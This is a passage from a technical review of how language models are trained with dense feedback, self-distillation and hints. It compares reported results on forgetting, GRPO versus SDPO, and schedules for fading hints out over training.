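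Dense feedback can also reverse forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and general conversations. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then had the original Qwen3-8B teach the fine-tuned one on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. The teacher still had the ability the student had lost, so the experiment does not show how much a student forgets when it learns a new skill from a teacher.

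Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OPDArena*. They trained five models on about 50,000 maths problems and evaluated them on five maths benchmarks and seven others. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model, Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training | Signal | Source of the answers | Maths | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.3% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Every token | Reference solutions | 47.3% | 48.5% |
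| Reinforcement learning | Final answer | The model itself | 45.4% | 52.1% |
| Distillation from the fine-tuned model | Every token | The model itself | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Distillation from the model trained by reinforcement learning | Every token | The model itself | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Distillation from a larger model | Every token | The model itself | 31.6% | 50.3% |

The two students with teachers of their own size received equally dense feedback on their own answers and learned about the same amount of maths. One student lost 4.1 percentage points on the other tasks, while the second lost nothing. Each had roughly reproduced its teacher, including what the teacher had forgotten. Three smaller models also scored lower on the other tasks with the fine-tuned teacher. Dense feedback alone is therefore not enough to cause forgetting, and training on the model's own answers doesn't always prevent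 it.

Xu and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation by distance. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning changed predictions on maths nearly seven times as much as distillation from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, did, on a measure related to KL divergence. Yet reinforcement learning caused no loss on the other tasks, while distillation lowered performance on them by 2.7 percentage points. The change in the model's predictions on those other tasks was a more consistent guide to forgetting, but it is less useful in practice because someone has to know in advance which abilities to check. It also explains less, since a change in a model's answers on a test is already close to what forgetting means.

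### Dense feedback over several tasks

A model can also be its own teacher if it gets extra information in that role, such as a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced one such algorithm, SDPO, and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on coding problems.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, gave both algorithms a harder test by training models on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, the model trained with SDPO solved 56.4% of problems from a maths competition, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end, the SDPO model's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before training. The model trained with GRPO had learned less in the first two stages but finished above its original level in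 every category.

The model trained with SDPO had more maths skill to lose, but that can't explain why its tool use ended so far below its starting point.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. When Wang and colleagues trained on coding alone, SDPO raised the score on a separate coding benchmark from 46.7% to 60.1%, while GRPO hardly changed it. SDPO's largest drop on any other benchmark was 2.7 percentage points. Most of the decline in scores appeared when models were trained on one task after another.

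Wang and colleagues also varied density within SDPO. In the standard version, the teacher's signal did not cover the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Extending the signal to that reasoning helped in training on tool use but hurt in training on maths or science. In the four-task sequence, it made performance decline earlier. They suggest that long reasoning contains redundant checks, formatting habits and mistaken claims, which the student then copies. Tool-use reasoning is short and has a fixed structure, so the student has less to copy by mistake.

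The teacher's stability also mattered. Two versions supplied a signal on the same kinds of token. In one, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after every update. After maths training, that student averaged 65.3% on five benchmarks, below the original model's 67.4%. In the other, the teacher moved about as far in total but only once every ten updates, and the student averaged 71.8%.

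A theorem in the paper connects these results to distance from the original model. It compares a student that fully adopts its teacher's preferences with the policy closest to the original among those with the same success rate. The student ends up further from the original whenever the teacher prefers some successful answers to others for reasons unrelated to success, such as format. Always using "8" as the label in the digit example has the same effect.

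In the sequence of four tasks, the model with denser feedback was ahead after practising maths but later lost most of that lead. Both tests took place without the teacher, so removing the feedback can't have caused the fall. The problem was poor retention of the skill through later training.

### Training with hints

A hint resembles physical guidance more than knowledge of results because it affects what the model does during an attempt. The model receives the hint as part of the question and could learn to rely on it, much as a robot could learn to follow a light above the correct door.

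Hints are useful because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail or all succeed. If each of G answers succeeds with probability p, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the probability of a mixed group as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When each of the eight answers in a group has a 1% chance of success, only 7.7% of groups contain both successes and failures. A hint that raises the chance to 30% increases that share to 94%. A hint that raises the chance to 99% lowers the share back to 7.7%, so too much help removes most of the learning signal.

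Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, give hints only after failure. Another language model writes the hints in advance from correct solutions. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. For the first 15% of training, the model works without hints.
2. After that, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. If any answer is correct, training continues as usual.
3. If all of them are wrong, the program adds a hint to the problem and lets the model try again. It begins with the relevant concept, moves on to a plan and finally gives a concrete calculation step, revealing each kind of hint a piece at a time.
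4. As soon as the model succeeds, the program stops adding hints and puts the successful answer in place of one of the failed ones.
5. GRPO trains on the new group. It treats the successful answer as a response to the problem with its hint, and the others as responses to the problem alone.

In a group of eight, the one successful answer gets a weight of about +2.6 in the update and each failed answer about −0.4. Without the hint, all the weights would be zero. Like bandwidth feedback, the hints become rarer as the model improves.

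When tested without hints, a seven-billion-parameter maths model trained this way averaged 50.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.2% after ordinary GRPO. Three quarters of this gain came from a total of ten more correct answers on three tests with only 30 or 40 problems each. In *AutoScaffold*'s results for a different model, the method did no better than GRPO (68.5% against 68.7%).

Giving hints from the start lowered the score by 9.2%, to about 46%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to dependence on hints. However, the score was still slightly higher than that of the model that never had hints, whereas the guidance hypothesis predicts a lower one. Early hints may instead be wasted, because many early failures come from problems the model soon overcomes by itself, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

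### Constant hints and fading hints

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result to a guidance effect. When the model failed a problem on every try, it read the reference solution, wrote hints for itself and tried again with each hint. GRPO then trained the model on both the hinted and the unhinted attempts. The researchers compared several ways of weighting the hinted attempts over the course of training. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on nine maths benchmarks, all tested without hints.

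| Hints during training | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% |
| No hints (ordinary GRPO) | 47.6% |
| Constant weight | 45.0% |
| Weight falls in a straight line | 48.3% |
| Weight falls exponentially, in stages | 51.3% |
| Weight falls as the model needs hints less | 53.8% |

Models trained with constant hints did worse than models trained without hints, while those whose hints were faded out did better, whichever form of fading was used. The results use each run's best saved version, judged by accuracy without hints, so a collapse late in training can't explain why constant hints did worse.

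They also measured how attempts with and without hints changed the model's weights. The changes that helped it solve problems with hints were often almost unrelated to the changes that helped it solve them alone. The hinted attempts kept producing strong training signals, so the model could keep getting better at using hints without getting better at maths.

The number of hints had a similar effect, and giving several was harmful only when it continued for too long. With several hints per failed problem, accuracy without hints rose quickly at first and then declined, while with one hint it rose more slowly but kept improving. With adaptive fading, several hints were better than one throughout, reaching about 51% accuracy after 220 updates compared with about 44%.

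The adaptive schedule sets the weight of hinted attempts using q, the share of not-yet-mastered problems that the model fails on every try. The weight is proportional to q⁵, up to a maximum of 1. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the weight is 0.59 when q is 90% and only 0.03 when q is 50%, so hints have little influence well before the model can solve most problems.

Establishing the complete guidance effect would also require these models' scores with hints present. The model trained with constant hints would probably do well on such a test, because its training rewarded accuracy with hints. The models would still differ from people, who are supposed to gain from frequent feedback mainly while it is present. In the experiment that varied the number of hints, extra hints at first improved accuracy on tests without hints. The opposite happened with Harnack and colleagues' seven-joint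 arm, which near-constant correction hurt only at first.

*AutoScaffold* varied frequency more directly. A student model practised household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it away. Every ten updates, a stronger model read records of the student's attempts and rewrote its advice for each type of task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues normally allowed advice in at most half of the groups of attempts. A student trained this way completed 93.9% of tasks when tested without advice. A student that received advice in every group completed 86.0%, about the same as the 86.7% reported for a model trained without any.

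Advising the student constantly therefore cancelled the benefit of good advice, but did little or no harm compared with giving no advice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that a student who is always advised never practises alone. The capped version could also withdraw advice from tasks the student had mastered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the 50% limit. The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its frequency. With a fixed set of advice written for another project, the student completed only 78.6% of tasks.

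### How much does success depend on a hint?

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to measure dependence on a particular hint. For each correct answer that the model writes with the hint, the program computes

log(probability of the answer with the hint / probability without it)

The average of these values, ρ, is the model's reliance on the hint. If the model succeeds with probability p(hint) when it has the hint, its probability of success without it must be at least

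p(hint) × e^(−ρ)

For example, suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time with a hint. If ρ is 0.5, it must succeed at least 49% of the time without the hint, but if ρ is 3, the guaranteed minimum is only 4%. Reliance is low when the hint reminds the model of a method it might have tried anyway, and high when the hint gives away an unexpected intermediate result, because the model would almost never have written the same solution alone. The formula describes a single model at one moment, so it does not predict how further training with the hint will change the model.

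### When should the help end?

*When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that guidance makes training updates less random but also biases them, because the model practises under conditions it will not face later. The randomness shrinks as the model improves, while the bias accumulates, so the theory predicts that guidance will hurt late in training and that the best weight to give it falls over time. This agrees with the results for constant and fading hints in *Teach to Learn*.

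Designers have automated this withdrawal in different ways. *LANG* (2026) first shows the model a complete solution, then smoothly shortens it to nothing. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) removes the hints for each problem after the model has practised it a set number of times. Both remove help whether or not the model is succeeding. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) instead reveals more of a solution when the model fails and less when it succeeds.

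The teacher in *AutoScaffold* also increased its help before reducing it. It could choose how much of the reference solution to reveal for each maths problem, and the average share it revealed rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 updates, then fell to 26.7% by the end. The student was still getting partial solutions at that point, but it scored 62.4% on tests without them, compared with 60.4% for a model trained without hints. A model can therefore learn to work well alone even if it still gets some help at the end of training.

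*SKILLC* (2026) distinguishes methods that keep written advice available when the model is in use from methods that remove it during training. *SKILL0* (2026) removes it in stages, after checking which pieces of advice still improve the model's score. In results that *AutoScaffold* lists for seven-billion-parameter models, SKILL0 completed 85.9% of household tasks without advice, while SkillRL, a method that keeps the advice, completed 89.9%. On questions that require searching for information, a smaller SKILL0 model did better without advice (40.8%) than a SkillRL model of the same size did with it (38.9%). Because the training methods differ, these gaps do not measure how much either model would lose without its advice.
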